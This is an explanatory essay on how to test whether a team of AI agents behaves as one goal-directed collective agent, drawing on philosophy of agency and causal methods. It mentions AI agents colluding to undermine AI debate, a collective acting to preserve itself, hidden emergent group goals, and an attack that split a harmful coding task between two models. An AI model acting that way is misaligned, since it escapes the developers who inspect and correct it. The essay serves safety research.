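# Testing whether a multi-agent AI system behaves as one goal-directed agent

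## The question and the explanations a test must tell apart

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out with little human direction at each step. Many current agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. An agent team, or multi-agent system, consists of several agents, called its members. Each member has its own inputs and actions, and the members' actions together produce an outcome.

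Such teams were still fairly rare when *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field, though some already traded assets worth millions of dollars or recommended actions to military commanders. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect much larger ones, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) names large collectives of agents as one of four routes by which AI might surpass whole organisations of people. A team's work can look the same from outside whether its members are separate parties whose efforts happen to add up, instruments of one controller, or parts of something that behaves as a single agent with its own goal.

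### An invented team

Suppose three AI agents order gloves and tape for a warehouse. Each Monday the forecaster uses past sales to predict how many boxes of gloves and rolls of tape customers will want. The buyer reads the forecast, the week's prices and the budget, and drafts an order. The approver passes the draft, trims it or sends it back. In an ordinary week the forecast is 60 boxes and 80 rolls, gloves cost $10 a box, tape costs $5 a roll, and the budget of $1,000 covers both exactly. After a year the warehouse manager notices that gloves have never run short, while tape runs short whenever money is tight, a pattern the manager does not remember asking for.

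A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. The buyer's policy might be to order the forecast quantities and to cut tape from the order when the money runs out. A joint policy covers all the members together. Here it turns sales records, prices and a budget into a finished order.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. One candidate for the warehouse team subtracts 3 points for each box of gloves and 1 point for each roll of tape by which the order falls short of the forecast. A week that is 24 rolls short scores −24 and one that is 10 boxes short scores −30, so an agent with this function would prefer the tape shortage.

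An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what else changes. If the manager replaces the forecaster's 60 with a 90 and leaves everything else alone, any change in the order comes from that number. The manager would learn less from weeks when the forecast happened to be 90, because whatever raised the forecast, such as a regional shortage, may have changed the prices too.

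### Goals as predictions

To predict a system's behavior by ascribing a goal to it, we suppose it has the goal, work out which action would best serve that goal in the situation, and expect that action. The candidate utility function makes this easy for the warehouse. If gloves rise to $12 a box, 60 boxes cost $720 and the remaining $280 buys 56 rolls of tape, so the team should fill the glove order and leave the tape 24 rolls short. If gloves rise to $20, a dollar spent on gloves saves 0.15 points and a dollar spent on tape saves 0.2, so the team should buy all 80 rolls and make do with 30 boxes. The priority switches at $15, which a manager who had only ever seen gloves come first would not guess. If the team did switch, that would be some evidence in favor of the ascribed goal.

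The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of predicting behavior the "intentional stance". According to *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021), Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from that stance. People and complex animals qualify, but a volcano does not, because physical laws and mechanisms predict its behavior better than any supposed wish to erupt.

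The criterion can also apply to groups. Hammond and colleagues use the example of termites, where the goal of building a mound would predict a colony's behaviour much better than a single termite's. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) also define collective agency by behaviour. A group is a collective agent if treating it as one agent rationally pursuing one goal successfully predicts its joint actions.

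In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit ask for more. They set out requirements that any agent has to meet and then argue that some groups meet them. An agent needs representational states, which encode how things are; motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and a capacity to process these states and act on them. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) notes that List and Pettit hold the three conditions to be necessary and, together, sufficient. To apply them to the warehouse, an investigator would have to examine how the team works internally. The forecast could count as a representational state, and the drafting and approving of orders as part of a capacity to act. The motivational state is harder to locate. The investigator would have to find where the preference for gloves is held and show that the ordering draws on it.

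List's examples show where he draws the line. Firms, courts and states qualify, and their members may disagree deeply about what the group should do without costing it that status. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not qualify. Neither do workers on strike or villagers who join forces to provide a public good, even though they act together and share some intentions, because the locus of agency remains the individual. He defends the reality of group agents by an argument from explanation: if social science cannot make sense of what a firm does without treating it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to believe that it is one. (Whether a group has a coherent set of beliefs to act on is a further difficulty, since majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another.)

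The two views therefore agree on many cases, and List presents Dennett's criterion alongside his own conditions as a prominent test for agency. They can differ on something like the termite colony, where assuming a goal predicts behavior well but it is far from obvious that anything in the colony represents a finished mound. Other accounts require more than either view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard theory of action explains intentional actions by the agent's mental states that cause them, although some philosophers hold that beings incapable of intentional action can also be agents.

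Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts the strongest sustained objection to group agents, by the philosopher Manuel Velasquez. Velasquez argued that only individuals have conscious minds in which intentions literally reside. In his view, a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, and the actions credited to it originate in its members.

That objection may be decisive for questions of blame, but it leaves intact most of what the behavioural view needs for prediction, since an as-if goal that correctly predicts a team's orders is still useful for forecasting. Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency. Under their approach, a positive result supports a claim about behaviour but leaves open whether the team believes or wants anything.

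### Why it matters for safety

Developers mostly examine AI agents one at a time. If a team can have a goal that none of its members has, developers could examine each member, find nothing wrong, and still have a dangerous team. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this worry with an imagined group of moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot only tries to raise engagement or filter out content that users dislike, but together the bots steer the users' political views. The same researchers describe a group-level goal like this as supervening on the members' objectives, which means that it cannot change unless something about those objectives changes. Even so, the goal might not be detectable in any one member, and the methods researchers use to look for goals inside a single neural network may not work on a group.

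They add that some aims could be useful to a collective without being useful to any member. For example, agents that come to rely on one another during a task might together act to keep the group running, though no single agent acts to preserve itself. AI agents may also form a collective agent more easily than animals did, because they can more readily share information, copy themselves and update their behaviour.

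Some safety methods depend on the answer. In AI debate, two AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot errors made by either. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this method requires the debaters to be real opponents. If they colluded, and in effect formed one agent with an aim other than truthful argument, the method's guarantee could fail. A test that ruled this out would be useful even if collective agents turned out to be rare.

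When Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025, there was better evidence for emergent capabilities than for emergent goals. They describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024) in which an attacker divided a harmful task between a strong but cautious model and a weaker, less restricted one. When the task was to produce vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the two together succeeded 43% of the time. The goal, however, came from the attacker. Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those built on language models, and they called their own discussion of it necessarily speculative.

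### Explanations that compete with a collective goal

Several more ordinary explanations could also account for the warehouse's full glove shelves, and a test is worth running only if its result depends on which explanation is true.

**One controller uses the others as tools.** Perhaps only the buyer cares about gloves. It words its requests so that the forecaster inflates the glove figure, and it tells the approver that the glove supplier is about to run out. The team then has no goal of its own and only serves the buyer's. Changing the members' aims one at a time can reveal this. If the buyer is changed to favour tape, the whole team's orders should shift toward tape, but the same change to the approver should make little difference. The controller may also be a person, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

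**Copies of one model act alike.** A company may well run all three agents on the same language model. If that model tends to treat protective equipment as essential, the forecaster will round up its estimate of the gloves needed, the buyer will protect glove orders from cuts, and the approver will pass them with little scrutiny. This looks like coordination, but each agent is acting on the same tendency regardless of what the others do.

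To tell the two explanations apart, the manager could stop the forecaster from padding its figure and watch the buyer. Mere copies would go on as before, so the glove order would fall by the missing amount, while members that jointly pursued full shelves would tend to make up the loss. However, copies might coordinate without communicating if each reasons that the others will choose as it does. Jørgensen and colleagues note that agents interacting with copies of themselves may call for a different notion of rational choice, but they do not work out that case.

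**Members pursue separate goals.** The forecaster may aim high on gloves because their sales are erratic and it loses marks whenever sales exceed its forecast. The buyer may favor gloves because it wants to avoid complaints and glove users complain loudest. The approver may just like to see the budget spent. Full glove shelves are then a by-product, as the public good is in List's example of the villagers. If one member's incentives change, it should follow its own interest, even if gloves then run short.

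This explanation is harder to separate from collective agency than the others are. Jørgensen and colleagues allow that a group whose members have different objectives, such as the buyers and sellers in a market, might still be usefully viewed as one agent. A test then has to compare how well this explanation and collective agency predict the group's behavior, and neither may be clearly better.

**The goal lies in the instructions or workflow that the designers wrote.** Somebody may have written "if over budget, cut tape" into the buyer's instructions months ago. The team would then be serving the designer's purpose by following a recipe. The glove price of $20 helps test this explanation, because at that price a team following a simple recipe would still cut tape, while a team maximizing the candidate utility function would cut gloves.

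Fourie reports that Peter French, an early defender of corporate agency, located it in an organisational flow chart and a set of decision rules that turn the acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation. On French's view, a written workflow could be what makes the team an agent. For predicting behaviour, the useful distinction is the narrower one between a team that does what the workflow prescribes and one that keeps pursuing the same outcome when the workflow gives no instructions or gets in the way.

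More than one of these explanations can be true at once, with a shared habit causing part of the pattern and a forgotten instruction causing another. The right fix depends on which explanation accounts for most of the pattern. The manager should replace the buyer if it controls the other agents, use a mixture of models if the agents share a habit, change the rewards if the agents have separate goals, and make a quick edit to the instructions if a stray line is responsible. If the goal belongs to the team as a whole, a single fix of this kind may not be enough, because the agents left unchanged could adjust to it.

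### Why a test must be able to fail

It is always possible to find a utility function that fits what a system has done. One way is to give every outcome the same number. An agent with that function is indifferent to everything, so whatever it does is as good as anything else it could have done, and no behaviour can count against the claim. Jørgensen and colleagues make the point in these terms: modelling something as an agent with a constant utility function produces no false predictions, and no predictions with any content either. (They go on to define formally when an agent is more than trivial in this sense.)

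A less obvious way is to write the function after the fact. If it gives 1 point to the exact sequence of orders in the warehouse's records for the year and 0 to every other sequence, the team appears to have pursued its goal all year without a mistake. The same method would make a team that chose its orders by rolling dice look just as successful.

The triviality problem is that "the team acts as if it had a goal" is true of every team until someone specifies the goal and what evidence would count against it. A tester therefore has to name the goal, or a small family of goals, before looking at the data that will decide the matter. The tester then uses it to predict orders in weeks that played no part in choosing the goal, preferably weeks in which somebody deliberately changed prices, forecasts or instructions. The score of those predictions also has to be compared with that of a null model,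 a deliberately unstructured comparison such as the same orders in shuffled sequence, which shows how well a goal would seem to fit by chance. These steps don't help if the goal is vague, because a goal like "keep the warehouse running" is compatible with nearly any order the team might place.

Even a well-designed test may fail to distinguish between two explanations. Suppose that at $20 a box the team still buys gloves first, taking 50 boxes and no tape. That refutes the utility function that gives 3 points for gloves and 1 for tape. But it fits a written rule to cut tape and a team that wants gloves at any price equally well. To separate those two, the manager has to intervene somewhere else, for instance by deleting the rule and seeing whether the team still fills the shelves with gloves in some other way.

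## Finding agents by causal experiment

Deleting one rule and watching the glove shelves is a single experiment. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a general procedure. The experimenter changes each part of a system in turn, records what responds, and uses the responses to work out which parts make decisions and what those decisions aim at. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

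A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets the definition, because it would charge a different amount if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that a definition based only on what a system actually does can wrongly include the rock. Their definition also rules out the empty ascriptions described above. An agent that is indifferent to every outcome has no reason to change its policy, so the experiments would show no response.

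Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where the tester draws its boundary. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat together with its design process does count, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI systems trained by reward. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy, once frozen, generally is not.

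### From variables to mechanisms

In the paper's first example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it does not.

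Three ordinary variables describe one run: the direction the mouse chooses, the position it reaches, and its utility. Arrows in the diagram show direct effects, running from direction to position and from position to utility. A wind-up toy that always turned right would have the same diagram.

To separate the mouse from the toy, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable that represents how it is produced. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness of the ice (0.75), the mechanism for utility is the placement of the cheese (0.9), and the mechanism for direction is the mouse's policy. A diagram with both ordinary and mechanism variables is called a mechanised causal graph, and it can include arrows between mechanisms.

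Experiments show where those arrows go. Going right reaches the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and leaves the ice unchanged, these probabilities swap. A mouse that knows about the change then goes left, so the graph gets an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese back and makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips 75% of the time, a mouse that knows this also goes left, so the graph gets an arrow from the ice mechanism to the policy. The toy's policy would get neither arrow.

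The mouse has to know about the change. It can learn and adapt if the experimenter puts it through many runs with the cheese in its new place, but not if the experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) formalizes this distinction by treating a change that agents know about before they choose their policies as an intervention on a mechanism variable, and a later change made without their knowledge as an intervention on an ordinary variable.

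One more experiment shows whether the mouse values its position or the cheese for its own sake. The experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that knows this no longer has a reason to care about the ice, so the ice arrow disappears, which shows that position mattered only as a route to cheese. The cheese arrow passes the corresponding check automatically, because nothing in the graph is downstream of utility. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow a terminal edge if it survives this check and also depends on the decision having some effect.

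### The three algorithms

The mouse was easy because we already knew who was deciding. The algorithms are for cases where we do not.

*Mechanised Causal Graph Discovery* takes as input experimental results that show how the other variables behave for each way of fixing some of them. For each ordered pair of variables W and V, the tester fixes all the others, sets W to one value and then another, and compares the resulting distributions of V. If the distributions differ under any setting of the other variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from W to V.

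It then labels the arrows between mechanisms. To label an arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism, the tester first makes everything directly downstream of W ignore W. If V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism, the tester labels the arrow terminal. Next, the tester makes everything directly downstream of V ignore V. If V's mechanism still responds, the tester removes the label, because the response cannot be aimed at V's effects.

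*Agency Identification* uses the result to classify each variable. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, a utility if its mechanism sends one, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. The output is a game graph, a diagram of each agent's decisions and goals.

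*Mechanism Identification* works in reverse, converting a game graph into a mechanised graph. It adds an arrow to a decision's mechanism from every mechanism that matters to choosing that decision well.

The main theorem states that the discovery and identification algorithms together recover the correct game graph if five assumptions hold:

- Each connected cluster of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
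- Every agent plays a best response in every situation, whatever the tester changes. (A best response is the policy that yields an agent the most utility, given what everyone else is doing.)
- An agent that finds several policies equally good always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
- The tester can make any variable depend on its inputs in any way at all, and the agents know when this happens.

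Two further theorems show that converting a game graph to a mechanised graph and back returns the original, but that starting from a mechanised graph does so only under extra conditions. This is because a mechanised graph can contain information that a game graph can't represent.

If the assumptions fail, the procedure can still find a real decision, provided the graph includes something the decision-maker cares about, the available interventions would change its best policy, and the decision-maker can respond to them. But the procedure may also label things as decisions when they are not.

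### Running it on the warehouse

Suppose the manager now turns the candidate utility function into a weekly penalty score. A missing box of gloves still adds 3 points and a missing roll of tape adds 1, but the manager measures shortages against customer demand. If the manager measured them against the forecast, the forecaster could eliminate the penalty by predicting no sales. The ordinary variables are customer demand, prices, the forecast, the draft, the final order and the penalty. Each has a mechanism. The mechanisms for the forecast, draft and final order are the policies of the forecaster, buyer and approver, respectively.

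The manager starts with the buyer and replaces the other two members with scripts that reproduce their usual behaviour. The approver's script passes every draft unchanged. If demand exactly matches the forecast in the week when gloves cost $12 a box, the buyer under the existing rule fills the glove order and leaves tape 24 rolls short.

The manager then reverses the rule and tells the buyer that each missing roll now adds 3 penalty points and each missing box adds 1. Under the new rule, the old draft would have a penalty of 72 points. If the buyer is trying to keep the penalty down, it will draft 80 rolls and 50 boxes, for a penalty of 10. That change of policy adds an arrow from the penalty rule to the buyer in the causal graph.

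To check whether the arrow is terminal, the manager tells the buyer that the approver will place a standard order whatever the draft contains, then reverses the rule again. A buyer that cares about the penalty now has no reason to redraft. If it redrafts anyway, it may only be reacting to the word "tape", and the arrow is no longer labeled terminal.

The manager then repeats the experiment for the forecaster and the approver, each time replacing the other two with scripts. Ruling out an effect takes more tests than finding one. With the approver fixed to a standard order, even a buyer that cared only about the penalty would not change its behavior, so the manager can leave out an arrow only after trying the other settings.

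| How the team really works | Who changes policy when the penalty rule changes | What the procedure returns |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer runs the team and the others do as it asks | The buyer | One decision-maker, the buyer |
| Each member pursues a score of its own | Nobody, unless the penalty affects that score | Three agents, if the graph includes all three scores |
| A written rule or a habit of the model settles the order | Nobody | No agent, unless the graph includes whoever writes the rules or trains the model |
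| All three members try to keep the penalty down | All three | One agent that makes all three decisions |

If the buyer runs the team, the forecaster's figures may well change in normal operation because the buyer has started asking for more tape, but the forecaster still turns requests into figures in the same way. Scripting the buyer stops the figures from changing, which is how the manager can tell a tool from a decision-maker.

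### Where it breaks for teams of language models

The algorithms work out the arrows between variables that someone has chosen, and the choice affects the answer. Kenton and colleagues show this with a thermometer. If the graph contains the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the algorithms label the blueprint a decision and correctness a utility. Without the blueprint, they label the thermometer the decision, and without correctness, they label it the utility. In the warehouse, if a manager forgot to include the penalty, the buyer could appear to value the order itself.

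Kenton et al., in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, accordingly limit the claim to discovering agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and contends that agency depends on a frame however we define it. This is a practical problem for agent teams because much of their communication is free text. The tester must decide whether a buyer's note to the approver is one variable, several, or part of the draft, and must be able to measure and set the chosen variables.

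**The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables.** On the AI Alignment Forum, zac_kenton (2022), in a post also titled *Discovering Agents*, estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. That is about right for the number of pairs, since the warehouse has 12 variables, counting mechanisms, and so 132 ordered pairs. But the published procedure also tests each pair under every setting of the other ten variables. With only two settings each, that would mean 1,024 combinations per pair and 135,168 comparisons in all, and a policy has far more than two settings. Language models also vary from one run to the next, so each comparison needs repeats. In practice, a tester would check a few arrows that matter, and failing to find an arrow would then be weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

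**A model with fixed weights adapts only through its context.** Most deployed language models do not change their weights, the numbers set by training, from one job to the next. If the buyer's policy is the whole mapping from anything it might read to what it would write, then changing the penalty rule cannot alter that policy, and the buyer is not an agent, as with the frozen policy.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) offers a more useful division. It distinguishes executing a policy that developers fixed in advance from generating one at run time using goals, observations and memory, and it allows for intermediate cases. On that view, the weights generate policies, and the buyer's warehouse policy is the one they generate from a particular briefing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly defines an agent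 as a map from changes in the environment to policies. The tester can then put the standing briefing on the mechanism side of the graph and the week's forecast and prices on the ordinary side. I think the tester has to make some choice of this kind before the experiment, because it determines what counts as adapting.

It also means that the member has to receive news of a change as text, either in its briefing or in records of earlier weeks. A buyer that starts each Monday with no memory and an old briefing will fail the test even if it would have responded strongly to the news. Only the member being tested should receive the news. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to changes that some agents know about and others do not, which fits a test where the manager tells only the buyer. Live members could spoil the test by passing the news on, which is another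 reason to use scripts.

The main theorem assumes that every member always plays a best response, so a language model that overlooks a line in its briefing will look indifferent to what the line says. The procedure also misses a member that can serve its own interests only by changing another member's policy. Suppose the buyer sets the forecaster's bonus each week before seeing the forecast, and the forecast affects only the buyer's score. The forecaster could still forecast well to encourage generous bonuses. In a game with this structure, Kenton and colleagues' procedure labelled the decision corresponding to the forecast a chance variable.

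Ryan Carey, commenting on the forum post, doubted that the paper gave a full procedure for identifying agents, because a physical system is not already divided into policies and other things. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that repeated interactions give a natural division. He also wrote that he saw the work's main value as conceptual, and that whether practical algorithms exist was almost irrelevant to that value. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it means that testers get less practical help than the word "algorithm" suggests.

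### Tests on trained systems

The 2022 paper works through its examples theoretically, using games whose structure is already known. Some later work uses only the definition. For example, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts it for AI systems in general without running the algorithms.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to an experiment by using adaptation to infer what a system intends. If an outcome is guaranteed and the system then changes its behaviour, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. The paper applies this test to published results on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its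 reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

They also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, by editing its prompts. When told to get a user to say "banana", it hinted at yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user's opening message already mentioned a banana but continued when it mentioned an apple, as one would expect if GPT-4's goal was to get the user to say "banana".

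In another of Ward and colleagues' cases, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test wrongly implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The added sentence was supposed to change only one fact about the world, but it changed something else too. The warehouse manager runs the same risk, since a buyer told that tape shortages now carry a 3-point penalty may take this as an instruction to buy tape.

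These demonstrations used single systems, fixed one outcome at a time, and did not build a mechanised graph. They support the idea that a language model's adaptation can be informative more than they support the full procedure. They also don't show how the procedure would perform on several models that talk to one another.

### One agent or several

Even if every experiment worked, the procedure would not settle whether the warehouse team is a collective agent. It finds decisions one at a time and then groups them by the utility variable they serve.

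That rule works for one agent that acts more than once. In one of the paper's examples, an agent makes two decisions in sequence, and a human may override each one. Both decisions respond to the same utility, so the algorithm correctly assigns them to one agent. In another example, a human and a robot share a utility, but only the human knows exactly what it rewards, and the robot has to learn by watching. All of their decisions respond to the shared utility, so the algorithm again returns one agent. Kenton and colleagues count this as an error because the human and the robot are two agents, and their assumption about clusters excludes such cases. They suggest that a condition on what each decision-maker can recall might separate the two, but leave this to future work.

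So the single agent in the last row of the table is not evidence that the team acts as one. Three members with the same bonus would get that result even if each ignored the others completely. The experiment would also identify members with different scores as separate agents, even if together they behaved exactly as one agent with one goal would.

The number of agents in a causal graph can also depend on the graph's level of detail. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system that two graphs fit, a detailed one with two agents and a coarser one with a single agent, and they give no general rule for when the coarser graph is legitimate. In the forum discussion, zac_kenton expected that merging variables would preserve whether a system contains any agency, but not how many agents it contains, though he had no results to show this. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that no earlier causal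 definition of agency formally considers collective agents. They supply the missing rule using causal abstraction, which tests whether a simpler model gives the same results as a detailed one under matching interventions.

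## When a group can be modelled as one agent

The warehouse manager can model the team in detail, as a forecaster, a buyer and an approver, each with its own policy, or more simply, as one decision-maker that reads the sales records, prices and budget and places an order. The manager can treat the team as one agent if the simple model still predicts the team's orders correctly after the manager changes the penalty rule or the way prices arise, at least for changes of that kind. If the model is right only for weeks the manager has already seen, it is a summary of the records. Jørgensen and colleagues define this idea formally.

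### What counts as an agent

They work with mechanised graphs, in which every ordinary variable has a mechanism variable that represents how its value is determined. A context for the buyer is a setting of every mechanism except the buyer's own policy, so it covers the penalty rule, the process that produces prices and the other two members' policies.

A rationality relation gives, for each context, the set of policies that an agent with a given utility function could rationally adopt. Under best response, the set contains every policy with the highest expected utility in that context. Under the original penalty rule of 3 points a box and 1 point a roll, the buyer's best policy is to buy gloves first when a box costs less than $15. If the manager reverses the penalties, the best policy is to buy tape first whenever a box of gloves costs more than $1.67.

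A member counts as an agent, relative to one utility function and one rationality relation, if its actual policy satisfies that relation for that function in every context. Because a single lapse disqualifies a member and real systems lapse often, Jørgensen and colleagues allow looser relations, such as one satisfied by any policy within a small margin of the best.

The utility function here is part of the tester's description, whereas Kenton and colleagues make it a variable in the graph. Jørgensen and colleagues explain the choice with two agents who both care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting more and the other fewer. Separate utility variables for the two agents would be logically linked, but a causal graph should contain only causal links. Leaving utility out of the graph also lets a tester ascribe a goal to a team even if no component of the system records it.

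An agent is non-trivial if it behaves differently in at least two contexts given the same observations. A script that orders 60 boxes whatever happens is an agent with a constant utility function, but it is a trivial agent.

This condition rules out less than it seems to because it restricts the behaviour but not the utility function. For example, a buyer's policy might change haphazardly whenever the manager rewrites the penalty rule. Every policy is a best response under a constant utility function, so this buyer counts as an agent, and it is non-trivial because its policy varies. The tester therefore still has to name a goal in advance.

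### How the two models have to match

To compare a detailed model with a simple one, the tester first decides which detailed variables each simple variable stands for. The tester can leave out some detailed variables but can't assign any of them to more than one simple variable. In the warehouse, the simple model's "order" could stand for the forecast, the draft and the final order together.

The tester then supplies two mappings from the detailed model to the simple one. The value mapping, τ, translates the values of variables. Here it keeps the final order and discards the forecast and the draft. The intervention mapping, ω, translates changes to mechanisms. For example, a new penalty rule in the detailed model becomes the same penalty rule in the simple model.

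The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change y that has a translation,

P(τ(V)) after y = P(V*) after ω(y)

where V stands for the ordinary variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the simple one. In words, the manager can make the change in the detailed model, let the members settle, and translate the result. Or the manager can translate the change first and make it in the simple model. Both routes have to lead to the same probabilities for every outcome. The equation also has to hold when the manager changes nothing. Since the members may be able to settle in more than one way, each side is really a set of probability distributions, one for each equilibrium, and the two sets must be identical.

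A tester could pass this test easily by translating only a few convenient changes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also define a strong abstraction, in which every possible setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The group is a collective agent if a valid simple model replaces the members' separate decisions with one decision that belongs to an agent.

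When one variable in the simple model stands for several members' actions, the intervention mapping applies only to changes that set all of those members' policies at once. If the manager rewrites only the buyer's policy, the change has no counterpart in the simple model, and the equation does not apply. So a team in which the buyer controls everything could pass the test, and the buyer's goal would appear to be the team's goal. To detect a controller, the manager still has to change the members' aims one at a time.

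An objection to mechanised graphs in general also applies to this framework. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent in a model drawn with mechanism variables but not in essentially the same model drawn without them.

### The actor and the critic

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. In a common design called actor-critic, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, chooses the action that the critic rates highest.

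Kenton and colleagues model the actor and the critic as separate agents. The actor's utility is the critic's rating of the action it chose. The critic's utility is the negative squared difference between that rating and the actual reward. Neither has the reward as its utility, yet the pair seems to pursue reward and to change the state of the world to get it.

A standard method for single agents misses this. It tests whether an agent has an incentive to influence something by checking for a path in the graph from the agent's decision through that thing to the agent's utility. The state of the world is not on the path from the actor's choice to the critic's rating, or on the path from the critic's rating to its error, so the method detects no incentive for either component to influence the state. Kenton and colleagues, who credit the worry to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, noted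 that the incentive does appear in their coarser, single-agent graph.

A small example shows why the coarser graph is valid. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.8. The reward arrives with probability 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. An accurate critic rates action 0 at 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 and action 1 at 0.74, so the actor picks action 1. If a tester swaps the two reward probabilities, the critic's ratings also swap, and the actor switches to action 0.

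Neither component alone has an incentive to obtain the reward. If the tester had frozen the ratings before the swap, the actor would have kept choosing action 1. The critic's expected squared error is about 0.19 whichever action the actor takes, so the rewarding action doesn't reduce it.

The simple model of Jørgensen and colleagues leaves out the critic. It has an action, a state, a reward and one agent, which picks the action with the higher expected reward. The agent compares expected rewards of 0.26 and 0.74, as the actor does with the critic's ratings. The same holds for any other probabilities, so the two models agree after every change to how states or rewards arise. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the simple model is a strong abstraction and that its agent best-responds to the reward. In the simple model, the state does lie between the action and the utility, so the standard method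 finds the incentive.

The proof requires the critic to rate both actions correctly, including the one the actor does not take. Best response alone does not guarantee this, because the critic's utility depends only on its rating of the chosen action. After the swap, for example, the critic could rate action 1 correctly at 0.26 and action 0 wrongly at 0. The actor would then stay with action 1, and neither component could do better by changing alone, but a single reward-maximiser would take action 0 and get 0.74. A pair that has never tried the other action could easily be in this position.

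### A shared goal is not enough

Two members can also have the same goal without being one agent. In an example by Jørgensen and colleagues, each of two members chooses 0 or 1. Each receives a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ.

Both choosing 1 and both choosing 0 are equilibria, because a member that switched alone would get nothing, although both choosing 0 gives half the utility. A single agent that made both choices would always choose 1 twice. The detailed model therefore has two possible results and the simple model has one, so the equation fails. The procedure of Kenton and colleagues would count the same pair as one agent, since both decisions respond to the same utility.

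The members in the example cannot randomise. If they could, there would be a third equilibrium, in which each chooses 1 with probability 1/3 and the expected payoff is only 2/3. A single agent would avoid this equilibrium too.

In the warehouse, the forecaster and the buyer might keep using an old order form for years because either one switching alone would garble the orders. They would share a goal and both act rationally, but they would do worse than a single agent would.

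Jørgensen and colleagues show that the problem disappears under what they call first mover rationality, where each member chooses as if its partner will respond to the choice. To reason this way, a member needs beliefs about which other parts of the system are agents and what they want. Each member then expects its partner to match its choice, for a payoff of 1 if both choose 0 and 2 if both choose 1. Both therefore choose 1, and the single-agent model becomes a strong abstraction of the pair.

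Both members are wrong about the order of events, since they choose at the same time. The mistake is harmless here because it leads both of them to the same choice. It would matter if the pair received a payoff of 1 only for choosing differently. Each member would then expect the other to adapt to its choice and would be indifferent between 0 and 1. The two might well choose the same number, which a single agent controlling both choices would never do.

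Members might also reason that any argument that persuades one of them will persuade the other. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) formalises this idea, known as superrationality. Superrational players in a symmetric game consider only the outcomes in which they all do the same thing and pick the best one, so here both choose 1. Copies of one language model have some reason to think like this, but it doesn't help them when they need to do different things.

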